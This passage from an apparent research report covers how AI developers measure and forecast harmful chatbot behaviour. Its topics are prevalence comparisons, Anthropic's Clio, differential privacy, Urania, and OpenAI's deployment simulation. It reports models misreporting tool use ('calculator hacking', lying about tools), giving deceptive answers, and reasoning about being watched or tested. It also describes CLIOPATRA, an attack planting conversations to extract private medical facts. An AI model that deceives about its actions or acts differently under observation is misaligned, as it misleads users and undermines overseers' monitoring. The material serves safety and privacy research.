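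| Same | Actualised reality distortion | 0.048% of conversations | Same, with a further check by Opus 4.5 | Missed cases and a barely tested grader |
| OpenAI, representative ChatGPT traffic, August 2025 | Deceptive answers | o3: 4.8% of responses; GPT-5 Thinking: 2.1% | Monitor reading the model's reasoning | Precision measured on a different mix of conversations |
| OpenAI, A/B tests, December 2025 | Deceptive answers | GPT-5.2 Thinking: 1.6% | Monitor reading the model's reasoning | Depends on how much the reasoning reveals |
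| Williams and colleagues, 700,000 ChatGPT conversations | Unsafe help with self-harm | GPT-5.4: 0.0037% of responses | Language-model graders | Only about 26 cases |
| SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's internal coding agents, five months | Moderate-severity alerts | Roughly 0.001% to 0.01% of sessions | Monitor, with human review | Vague denominator; includes deliberate tests |
| OpenAI, replayed internal coding sessions, April 2026 | Misaligned actions at severity 3 of 4 | GPT-5.5: 0.01% of final turns | Monitor | New kinds of misbehaviour score too low |
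| OpenAI and OpenAI, forecasts for ChatGPT, April and July 2026 | Output that breaks the harassment policy | GPT-5.5: 0.056% of turns; GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.0086% | Automated labels | Forecasting process changed between the two |

OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis and mania can't be meaningfully compared with the 0.076% for severe reality distortion potential on Claude.ai, even though the figures are almost identical. OpenAI counted people who seemed unwell, whatever ChatGPT said to them, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up, whether or not the user was unwell. A service could therefore have a high rate on one measure and almost zero on the other.

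Both companies measured emotional attachment, but they may have used different thresholds, so we can't tell from their data which chatbot's users are more attached. Sharma and colleagues found severe attachment in about one in 1,200 conversations, or 0.08%, which falls between OpenAI's rates for messages and for weekly users. Adding their moderate cases raises the rate to about 0.28%. OpenAI's threshold for "heightened" attachment could correspond to the severe cases alone, to the moderate and severe cases together, or to neither.

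Combining OpenAI's own figures can also give impossible results. In July 2026, OpenAI forecast that about 0.03% of GPT-5.5's turns would contain a disallowed response related to mental health. Dividing that by the 0.01% of messages that showed signs of psychosis or mania in October 2025 would give a failure rate of 300%. The two categories differ, and the model, the users and the measurement process had all changed between the two dates.

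The studies also covered different traffic. Williams and colleagues excluded business customers, programs that use OpenAI's models directly, and users who had not let the company use their data to improve its models. The disempowerment study covered only consumer conversations on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues expect rates to differ between companies partly because different models attract different people, so a company with many lonely users could have a higher rate than its competitor even if its model gave better answers.

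A ranking would also reward poor detection. If two services have the same true rate of harm, but one company's classifier catches 90% of cases and the other's catches 45%, the first company will report a rate twice as high, assuming few false flags, and the second will look safer.

Sharma and colleagues have released their grading prompts so that other companies can apply the same definitions. Shared definitions would make companies' rates easier to compare, but a grader can make different mistakes on different models' answers, as Fiedler found with Gemma and Qwen. A fair comparison would need a human-labelled random sample from each service. It would also need separate rates for each topic, because one chatbot may be used mainly for relationship advice and another mainly for code.

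## Can usage be summarised without anyone reading the conversations?

Labelling a random sample means reading strangers' conversations, and people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. Some developers therefore have a language model do the reading and show staff only totals and short descriptions of groups of conversations. Anthropic's tool for this is Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tool works, and Sharma and colleagues used it for their disempowerment study.

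Clio can count conversations in categories that staff choose in advance. It can also find kinds of use that nobody thought to look for, and it is much better suited to this than to measuring the rate of a rare harm.

### How Clio works

Analysts begin with a random sample. They can sample conversations directly, or sample the model's responses and take the conversation around each one, which makes long conversations more likely to be included. Clio then processes the sample in five steps:

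1. Extract an attribute. A small model reads each conversation and answers a fixed question, such as what the user is asking for. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and other identifying details. Ordinary code works out simpler attributes, such as the number of messages.
2. Cluster the answers. Another model converts each answer into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then places k centre points among the embeddings, assigns each answer to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats.
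3. Drop small clusters. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. Describe the rest. A larger model reads 50 random answers from the cluster and 50 similar answers from outside it, then writes a short name and a two-sentence description. It never sees the conversations themselves.
5. Audit the descriptions. A model scores each one from 1 (it could identify an individual) to 5 (it identifies nobody), and Clio removes those that score 1 or 2.

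Clio also sorts the clusters into a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a few dozen broad topics and work down to thousands of narrow ones. Anthropic keeps the value of k secret, because anyone who knew it would know how much coordinated activity they could carry out before it formed its own cluster. In 2024, a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that price, running Clio on all of the invented service's traffic would cost about $4,900 a day.

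### How accurate are the summaries?

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on conversations whose topics they already knew. They had Claude write 19,476 synthetic chats in 15 languages, starting from 20 broad topics and working down to individual requests. Clio summarised and clustered the chats without being given the topics, then matched each cluster to one of the 20. It put 94% of the chats under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set of 19,488 chats about 18 harmful or unethical topics, such as making illegal drugs, its accuracy was 84%. The researchers attribute the drop partly to overlap between the topics and partly to Claude's reluctance to deal with such material, which also lowered the quality of the synthetic chats.

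Both tests are much easier than measuring a rare harm, because each topic made up about 5% of the chats on average. Clio put 6% of the ordinary chats under the wrong topic. If those mistakes were spread evenly, each topic would wrongly receive about 0.3% of all chats, about 30 times the share of harmful conversations on the invented service.

Staff also checked the steps by hand and judged 96% of Clio's summaries of 200 real conversations to be accurate. The inaccurate summaries were mostly of long conversations, where Clio left out some of the user's requests. In a review of 5,904 cluster assignments, about 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster didn't clearly belong there.

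These checks were about the topics of conversations. Asking Claude to judge how a model behaved or how a user felt is harder, and Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns researchers not to cite the accuracy figures in support of such judgements. It also recommends against using cluster descriptions to measure how common a harm is, for several reasons:

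- If a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even when nothing went wrong.
- The instructions for writing descriptions slightly favour clusters that describe harmful behaviour, so the wording can be too severe. Ordinary legal guidance may become "uncredentialed legal advice".
- Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and one topic can end up split among several of them.
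- About 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic, but each conversation goes into only one cluster.

Anthropic recommends measuring prevalence by sorting conversations into fixed categories, including one for "nothing notable", and using clusters only to understand what each category contains. The disempowerment study did this with its severity scales, but the resulting counts still rely on a grader's labels, which have not been corrected for errors.

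Privacy also makes mistakes harder to find. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that nobody can check by reading the conversations. During a trial with outside researchers, Anthropic threw out all the answers to one question because it strongly suspected this had happened.

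### Checking a classifier against clusters

A developer can use clusters to find where its safety classifiers are failing. Tamkin and colleagues took a random sample of 500,000 Claude.ai conversations from late 2024, some of which Anthropic's classifiers had flagged as harmful. Separately, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet give every conversation a "concern" score from 1 (completely benign) to 5 (extremely concerning). For each cluster, they compared the share of conversations flagged with the average concern score. The correlation across clusters was 0.71, so differences in one measure account for about half of the variation in the other.

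The clusters where the two measures disagreed were the most useful. Where the classifiers flagged many conversations but the concern score was low, the flags were probably false alarms. The classifiers often flagged requests for help with a CV, perhaps because CVs, like requests to track someone, contain many personal details. They also flagged security-related programming questions and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

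Where a cluster had a high concern score but few flagged conversations, the classifiers were probably missing harm. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's rules forbid. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, but only 31% in a cluster of unconstrained fictional roleplay with sensitive themes.

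The 31% isn't the classifiers' sensitivity, because some of the roleplay may have been within the rules. Tamkin and colleagues treated the concern score as correct for this comparison, after finding that the model's scores correlated at 0.84 with those of human reviewers on 200 conversations. But safety tools had already flagged half of those conversations, so the check is little evidence of how well the score picks up harm that the tools miss. The score also covers more than rule-breaking. Its instructions give possible self-harm as an example of a 4, and a misuse classifier might be right not to flag a user in distress.

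Reviewers can use even an imperfect comparison to decide where to look. On the invented service, a classifier with 90% sensitivity misses 100 harmful conversations a day, and reviewers who read unflagged conversations at random find one harmful conversation in every 100,000 they read. If 40 of the 100 are in one cluster of 400 conversations with a high concern score, reviewers who sample that cluster will find one in every ten. The developer can then make the cluster a separate group in its stratified sample.

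### Rare cases and safety investigations

Clio finds patterns that many conversations share. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it is no use for finding a single example of extreme misuse. This is because of how it forms and names clusters. Suppose the invented service's developer runs Clio on one million conversations, of which about 100 are harmful. If these are spread evenly over 20 subjects, each subject has only five conversations, too few to form a cluster.

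The k-means algorithm assigns every conversation to a cluster, so five requests about nerve agents might be grouped with 95 about chemistry homework. The model that names the cluster reads 50 of the 100 summaries, including two or three of the harmful ones, and is instructed to choose a name that reflects most of them. It will probably choose a name about homework. If it names the cluster after the worst requests instead, the 95 homework questions end up under a label about chemical weapons. An analyst who sees only names and sizes would therefore think there were either zero or 100 harmful requests, when there were five.

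Anthropic uses a different version of Clio to enforce its rules. These safety runs omit the minimum cluster sizes and the audit of descriptions, and staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Only a few authorised people can see the results. When a cluster looks suspicious, designated reviewers may read conversations that Anthropic has flagged for breaking its rules. Anthropic discloses that safety runs can be linked to accounts in a help page for users, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*

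Safety runs can expose operations that look harmless when each conversation is read alone. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. In another, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt to get Claude to engage in sexually explicit roleplay. Anthropic also ran Clio to look for kinds of misuse it had not anticipated, once after giving Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024 and again before that year's US elections.

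When a run is for research, Anthropic's staff see only the aggregated results, but they sometimes have to read the conversations for enforcement. If a research run turns up violations, the researchers pass the aggregated results to the company's enforcement team.

### What do the descriptions reveal?

Clio produces free text, which makes a mathematical guarantee of privacy difficult, so Tamkin and colleagues relied on testing. They had a model check each stage of an analysis of 5,000 conversations for private information, meaning details that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation. The model found such details in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the cluster descriptions, nearly all of which got the top privacy score.

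The audit covered far fewer descriptions than conversations. If clusters averaged 100 conversations, the size Tamkin and colleagues assume when estimating costs, it covered only about 50 descriptions. By the rule of three, finding nothing private in 50 descriptions is compatible with a true rate of up to 6%.

The audit also depends on the model that did the scoring. On 1,237 test examples, the model correctly judged whether the text was private 98% of the time. But Clio uses the same model to remove private clusters, so both the filter and the audit would miss any kind of leak that the model doesn't detect.

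### Differential privacy

Hiding small groups doesn't protect people if the remaining counts are exact. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations, with 70% showing low frustration and 29% medium. Even if Clio suppresses the third category, anyone can work out that the one remaining user was highly frustrated.

Differential privacy prevents this kind of deduction by adding random noise, which limits how much one person's data can change a published result. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, give the standard definition. Take any two datasets, x and x′, that are identical except that one has an extra record. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible results,

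Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less difference any one record can make. The other term, δ (delta), is a tiny allowance for failure. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, adding a record can make a result at most e (about 2.7) times as likely. If someone initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular record is in the data, the published result can raise that to at most about 23%.

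Suppose the 1,000 harmful conversations on the invented service come from 1,000 different users, and the developer counts each user at most once. Adding or removing one user changes the count by no more than 1. To achieve ε = 1, the developer adds a random whole number X, whose possible values become less likely by a factor of e with each step away from zero:

Pr[X = k] = (1 − e⁻¹) / (1 + e⁻¹) × e^(−|k|)

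The noise X has a standard deviation of √(2e⁻¹) / (1 − e⁻¹), or about 1.4. The published count will be between 997 and 1,003 about 97% of the time. This noise is negligible compared with the sampling error from 960,000 reviews, which can put the estimate off by 200 in either direction. Adding noise does not remove a classifier's false flags from the count.

If one user could add as many as ten to the count, the developer would need ten times as much noise to give that user the same protection. The standard deviation would then be about 14, which is still small compared with 1,000.

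Noise matters more when groups are small. If the developer divides the same 1,000 users among thousands of narrow kinds of misuse and adds noise to each count, a kind with two users could easily appear to have none, or four. For every 10,000 kinds that nobody attempted, about 2,700 would get a positive count by chance. The developer can remove most of these false counts by publishing only counts above a threshold, but this also removes real kinds of misuse that have few users.

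Google already publishes counts this way. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a system for Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on Google's Pixel phones. A language model sorts transcripts into topics inside secure hardware designed to keep out Google's own staff. The system then adds noise to the number of transcripts on each topic, with ε = 1 for each user. Analysts can change the model's question freely because the noise protects users whatever the question. Even a question written to single out one person would not reveal that person's answer. Slides published by USENIX (2026) give reminders and business meetings as examples of common topics, and an "alien encounter" as a rare one that the system would withhold.

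### What Urania loses

A developer can add noise to a number but not to a sentence. Urania, a research system from Google, therefore adds all of its noise before a model writes any descriptions:

1. It clusters the conversations with a version of k-means that adds noise when choosing the centres.
2. It adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that appear too small.
3. A model picks up to five keywords for each of a sample of conversations in the cluster, from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common.
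4. A model writes the description from these keywords alone.

The last model never receives a conversation, so it can't repeat anything from one. Clio's protection depends on how well a language model removes private details, but *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) points out that its own guarantee does not.

Urania's privacy protection causes a severe loss of detail. Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio on a public set of conversations, and measured how many of the topics in the simplified Clio's summaries also appeared in Urania's. The table shows the total ε that Urania uses for clusters, cluster sizes, keyword counts and the keyword list.

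| Setting | Total ε | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 91% |
| "Very low privacy" | 17 | 72% |
| "Low privacy" | 14 | 46% |
| "Medium privacy" | 8 | 27% |
| "High privacy" | 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300 between the very low and high privacy settings. Even the high setting (ε = 5) gives much weaker privacy than the worked example (ε = 1). One conversation can make a result up to 148 times as likely at ε = 5, compared with 2.7 times at ε = 1. The guarantee also applies to each conversation separately, so a user with many conversations gets less protection.

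In one example of the lost detail, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The simplified Clio put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", probably because "Russian" wasn't on the keyword list. A new kind of misuse could disappear from the summaries in the same way, because a word gets onto the list only if it appears in many conversations or comes from public data.

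Language models that compared the two sets of summaries chose Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. This is weak evidence that the summaries are useful, since both sets scored below 1.4 out of 5 when a model rated them separately. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models chose Urania's summaries because their broader categories seemed comprehensive, and that people would be more likely to notice the missing detail.

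Google's own test of leakage is not very informative either. Knop and Liu report how well a simple attack detected whether a sensitive conversation was in the data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio. With 200 runs, chance alone typically moves such a score by about 0.04, so the difference may be noise. The attack was also too weak to show much about how well either system would resist a determined attacker.

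### Can an outsider extract private facts?

The simplest kind of leak is a description that repeats something private word for word. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested for this by planting unique strings, such as invented email addresses and phone numbers, in about 60% of 3,000 synthetic conversations. When the cluster descriptions quoted example conversations, they exposed a planted string in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained one. Mehta then withheld clusters of fewer than 25 conversations and deleted any text that matched certain patterns. After these changes, no planted strings leaked, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32.

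Clio should leak less than a system that quotes its users, because its model writes descriptions from summaries and is instructed to leave out identifying details. Mehta's defences may work less well in practice than they did in the test. Some of the deletion patterns were designed to match the planted strings, but a real developer doesn't know in advance what a private detail will look like. The benchmark also counts only exact copies, so it would miss a paraphrase that still identified someone.

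*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested what an attacker could learn from Clio. The paper assumed the attacker could add conversations to the traffic Clio analyses, knew which models and settings Clio used, and could read the published descriptions. The attacker also knew the target's age, gender and at least one symptom, and wanted to find out which disease from a known list the target had. Annamalai and colleagues ran the attack on their own copy of Clio, not on Anthropic's live system, and targeted 100 synthetic medical chats, each mixed with 1,000 real conversations from a public dataset.

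The attack recovered the medical history in up to 65% of the chats, and nearly every answer it gave was correct. Guessing the disease from the known facts alone would be right 22% of the time. The 65% comes from a version of Clio that used Qwen models. With Anthropic's Claude models, the attack recovered only 17%. A guesser would get more right than that but wouldn't know which guesses were correct, while the attacker could rely on every answer.

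The attack also became less effective as the number of conversations grew. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it succeeded for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The last figure is based on two of 100 targets, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.6% to 7%. Anthropic's published studies have used samples of about 250,000 conversations or more, where the rate may be lower still. Annamalai and colleagues argue that even a few certain recoveries are a serious breach, because privacy should hold for every user, not just the average one.

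The attack extracted the disease from 163 descriptions across four families of models, and Clio's auditor didn't flag any of them as a privacy violation. It gave more than half of them the best possible score, explaining that they contained no names or places and that the symptoms were generic. An age, a gender and an illness fit thousands of people, but they can identify one person to a reader who already knows something about that person. The auditor didn't consider what a reader might know.

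Annamalai and colleagues also tried the attack on Urania, (Kairouz also co-wrote the Urania paper.) At ε = 25, between 15% and 51% of the attacker's answers were correct, depending on the models, compared with 100% for Clio. At ε = 50, the answers were always correct with Qwen models. Both settings are too loose for the mathematical guarantee to mean much, and the protection at ε = 25 came from noise that sometimes put an unrelated disease in the description. A developer that only needs a rate can avoid much of the problem by publishing noisy counts in fixed categories, as Google does for Recorder, because these contain no free-text descriptions to exploit.

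### The Imperial College audit

Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack to Anthropic, which acknowledged the risk and commented on how feasible the attack would be. It said it was exploring tighter limits on access to Clio and better filters for sensitive content, both when extracting attributes and when describing clusters. Annamalai and colleagues doubt that such measures will be enough without a formal guarantee, since filters miss things and attackers can disguise what they are doing. In their tests, a stealthier version of the attack produced innocuous-looking descriptions and still always gave correct answers.

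In August 2026 Anthropic published cluster descriptions from the outside researchers' studies. Before the release, it gave them to a privacy lab at Imperial College London, along with $1,000 of Claude credits and a threat model, which is a statement of the attackers and harms a system should withstand. Given two weeks, the lab failed to identify any users or violate the threat model in any other way. It did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the description repeated phrases distinctive to the software. Anthropic doesn't consider this a privacy violation, since it exposed no person or organisation, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially and to test future releases with the lab's method.

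The lab worked from finished descriptions and could not add conversations before Clio analysed them, so its failure to identify anyone does not show whether an attack like CLIOPATRA would work. Anthropic had considered planted conversations when writing the threat model and judged them impractical. It publishes a study's dates only afterwards, so attackers would not know when to act or what question the researchers were asking. Their conversations would also have to be randomly selected from a very large volume of traffic, form a cluster, and pass automated and human review. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but "far out of proportion to the reward".

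Annamalai and colleagues object that Clio's privacy then depends mainly on how hard it is to insert a large number of conversations, potentially millions. They say malicious groups already do this routinely. Anthropic attributed 5,380 fraudulent accounts to Moonshot AI, which shows that operations can be large. Annamalai and colleagues also argue that giving outside researchers access creates a new kind of attacker, such as a researcher or an acquaintance who knows how a study will work and plants conversations to match.

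Anthropic's threat model treats malicious researchers separately from people who plant conversations. Anthropic argues that researchers can't run Clio themselves and that staff review every study design. These safeguards would not stop a researcher from telling someone else the study's questions. That would remove one obstacle for an attacker, though the planted conversations would still have to get through random sampling and human review.

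The objection seems right about the audit, which didn't test the attack that worked on the local copy. Anthropic may still be right that the attack is impractical against its real system, where samples are larger and people check the output. It could find out by adding synthetic medical chats to a full-sized run with the usual sampling and review, and letting independent testers plant their own conversations. Annamalai and colleagues recommend that audits assume a stronger attacker than seems most practical today, which here would mean telling the testers the study's question and dates in advance.

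## Can a new model's rates be predicted before release?

All the rates so far come from traffic that a model has already handled. A developer deciding whether to release a new model has no such traffic, and ordinary safety tests are a poor substitute. The test prompts are usually difficult on purpose, so the failure rate on them can be hundreds of times the rate in real use. Models can also often distinguish tests from real use.

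OpenAI's alternative, called deployment simulation, is to replay recent conversations with the new model writing the responses, then count the harmful outputs. This has been good at predicting which common kinds of misbehaviour will rise or fall sharply. But it has been badly wrong about some rates, and it can't detect harms too rare to appear in the sample. For those harms, researchers have tried to estimate very small probabilities directly, or to extrapolate from the prompts that come closest to producing harm.

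### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Take a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and delete everything after it. The part that remains is the prefix.
2. Have the new model write the next response to each prefix, in conditions as close as possible to the real service.
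3. Run an automated audit of the responses to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the grader's instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, including any new ones, and grade the responses. The share that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real traffic and compare.

The forecast predicts the rate at which the grader will flag responses, which may differ from the true rate of harmful responses. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses from any model. The forecast and the later measurement would both be slightly above 0.1%, so they would agree closely even if the true rate had doubled from 0.01% to 0.02% in the meantime.

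The simulation also covers only one response per conversation. The old model wrote the earlier responses in the prefix, so the method can't show a new model gradually steering a conversation in a direction the old one would not have. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

They tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories, of which 11 were disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine were mostly forms of deception, such as lying about what a tool returned. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, they publicly registered their predictions and scoring rules on 6 March 2026, around the time of its release. They then improved the simulation and registered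 new predictions on 20 April, a day before they looked at the real rates. OpenAI did not have these final predictions when it released the model.

### Predicting the direction of change

For nine of the disallowed-content categories, OpenAI also had a test built from difficult prompts, collected from cases where earlier models misbehaved. Three releases gave 27 comparisons. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). For large changes across all 20 categories, the simulation predicted the right direction 84% of the time.

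With only 13 comparisons, the Wilson interval for 12 out of 13 is wide, from 67% to 99%. In five comparisons the simulation was right and the difficult prompts were wrong, and the reverse never happened. But three of those five concern extremism, where no model failed any of the difficult prompts, so the prompts showed no change and this was counted as a wrong answer.

The 92% also applies only to rates that turned out to change a lot, and a developer can't know in advance which those will be. The share of large predicted changes that come true is more useful. In the published figures for the same 27 comparisons, the simulated rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 cases. The real rate moved in the predicted direction in 10 of these, and by a factor of at least 1.5 in 7. A large predicted change is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that the real rate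 will change by that much.

Across all 60 forecasts, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale. This figure makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are, because common problems tend to stay common from one model to the next and rare ones tend to stay rare. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The typical error is also nearly the same for both, a factor of about 1.5.

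### Where the forecasts failed

Williams and colleagues had expected the simulation to predict rates better than assuming that nothing changes, but it did not. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 responses.

| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
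| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

They scored each forecast by how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were correct. For a forecast p, and K flagged responses out of N, the score is

−[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

and lower is better. The simulation scored better than the no-change assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. To test the difference, they calculated the average again for every possible way of swapping the two methods' scores within categories. About 66% of these swaps gave the simulation a result at least as good as its actual one (p = 0.66), so there is no evidence that it was better.

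Common categories have the most influence on this score. The simulation's loss on fabricated facts was larger than its overall deficit, so it would have won without that category. But its success in predicting the rise in lying about tools had almost as much influence, and without that success it would have lost by a much wider margin. Before it was corrected, a transcription error put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change assumption look worse than it was, and p was 0.20.

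The no-change assumption is hard to beat because consecutive models are often similar. The simulation's estimate was closer than the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It was closer in only 3 of the 9 categories where the rate changed less, because its errors were larger than the changes themselves. But the no-change assumption cannot reveal new problems, and finding them is the main reason for testing a model before release.

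In six of nine categories, the simulation did better than rate estimates derived from the difficult prompts (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this result as confirmatory, because they corrected a mistake in the difficult-prompt estimates after seeing the real rates.

### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had run a search. The behavior first appeared with GPT-5.1. It is the best example of what the method can find, although the method also predicted its rate least accurately.

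Williams and colleagues ran their audit on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1 and found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have caught it before release. It was the only significant new misalignment they know of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. But the test was retrospective, and finding one fairly common behaviour is weak evidence about how often the audit would miss others.

The forecast rate for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 responses, well below GPT-5.2's 11.0. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast and more than triple GPT-5.2's rate. In 700,000 responses, that is about 246 cases instead of the predicted 12 or so. A developer relying on the forecast would have wrongly expected a large improvement.

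### An unfaithful simulation or different users?

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated service differs from the real one, or because people use the new model differently. Williams and colleagues separated the two after release by also running GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own traffic:

forecast / real rate = (forecast / simulation on GPT-5.4's traffic) × (simulation on GPT-5.4's traffic / real rate)

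The first factor measures the effect of using old conversations, since the model and the simulated conditions are the same in both runs. The second measures how far the simulated rate is from the real rate when the simulation uses the new traffic. Suppose the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a simulation on the new traffic gives 5, and the original forecast was 8. The simulated conditions halved the rate and the older conversations raised it by 60%. These errors partly cancelled, so the forecast was only 20% too low.

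The largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the simulated conditions. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated responses differently from the real service, and they say they have since fixed it. This is encouraging because a developer can fix its own software but can't control what users will ask. However, these releases were all closely related, and a model with major new abilities could change usage much more.

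If the simulation's bias is similar for the old and new models, a developer can reduce the resulting error by comparing their simulated rates. The simulated harassment rate fell 3%, from 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Applying that fall to GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of about 54, much closer to GPT-5.4's real rate of 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. For help with non-violent wrongdoing, however, the adjustment would make the forecast worse, lowering it from 12.0 to 8.0 when the real rate was 11.4.

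Usage and OpenAI's standing instructions also change while the same model is in service, and consecutive models often behave similarly. This probably explains why the typical category's rate varied more within one deployment than between models. For the categories that varied most, however, the changes between models were larger. A prefix can therefore become outdated while the same model is still in service. Williams and colleagues forecast GPT-5.4's rates for 12 to 26 March from conversations that ended in January, and they now think more recent ones would have been better.

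### Can the model tell that it is a simulation?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues checked how recognisable the simulations were by giving GPT-5.2 complete records of conversations and tasks and asking whether each came from real use or an evaluation. The model classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of the records from each traditional evaluation. When it mistook a real conversation for a test, it was often because the user was trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

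The detector often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The simulated conversations lack these clues because real users wrote their prompts.

Williams and colleagues also searched the model's written reasoning for "metagaming", their term for reasoning about how others will grade or oversee its work. They found it in 0.12% of real conversations and 62% to 76% of records from alignment evaluations. The simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

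The match may be partly accidental. A commenter on the forum version of Williams and colleagues' work notes that models become suspicious when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, which also happens in real use, and thinks this explains why awareness was slightly lower in the simulations that did not reproduce tools. A newer model might also notice differences that GPT-5.2 missed, so a developer would need to repeat the test for each release.

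### Simulating coding agents

Coding agents are harder to simulate because their behaviour depends on files, networks and other programs, which may have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the damage the simulation is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead had another language model play the part of the tools. They worked with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, and gave the model that imitated the tools four kinds of help:

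- the original session, so that it could repeat a real result when the new agent ran the same command
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands safely
- a database of real tool calls and the responses to them
- read-only access to network services.

They then showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same session and asked it to pick the real one. Without the help, it picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, it did so 49.5% of the time, about what random guessing would give. A better judge might still find differences, since they had tuned the simulation against GPT-5.4.

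Simulating GPT-5.4 on its own sessions also produced rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones. OpenAI used this method in its tests of GPT-5.5 on internal coding sessions, described earlier.

With later models, the grader may be the weaker part of the method. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra is better aligned, but Astra's reasoning is also harder to monitor, so the grader may have missed some misbehaviour, which could explain part of the fall.

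### The record since GPT-5.4

A forecast is most useful as evidence if the developer later checks it. OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the simulation.

The new version seems more faithful. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on that model's own traffic, the typical simulated rate was within a factor of 1.2 of the real one, and most of the remaining differences could be noise. But this tests only the simulated conditions, not whether old conversations can predict how people will use a new model.

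OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise 40% with GPT-5.6 Sol, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and that disallowed mental health responses would fall by about 40%. It tested for changes at a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories. Testing ten categories this way should produce about one apparent change even if nothing has changed, so these two forecasts are fairly weak evidence until OpenAI compares them with real traffic.

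All of these rates are for the model without filters and other safeguards. OpenAI expects users to see fewer harmful responses than it forecasts, so the forecasts are better for comparing models than for estimating how much harm reaches users.

### Estimating the chance of a rare response

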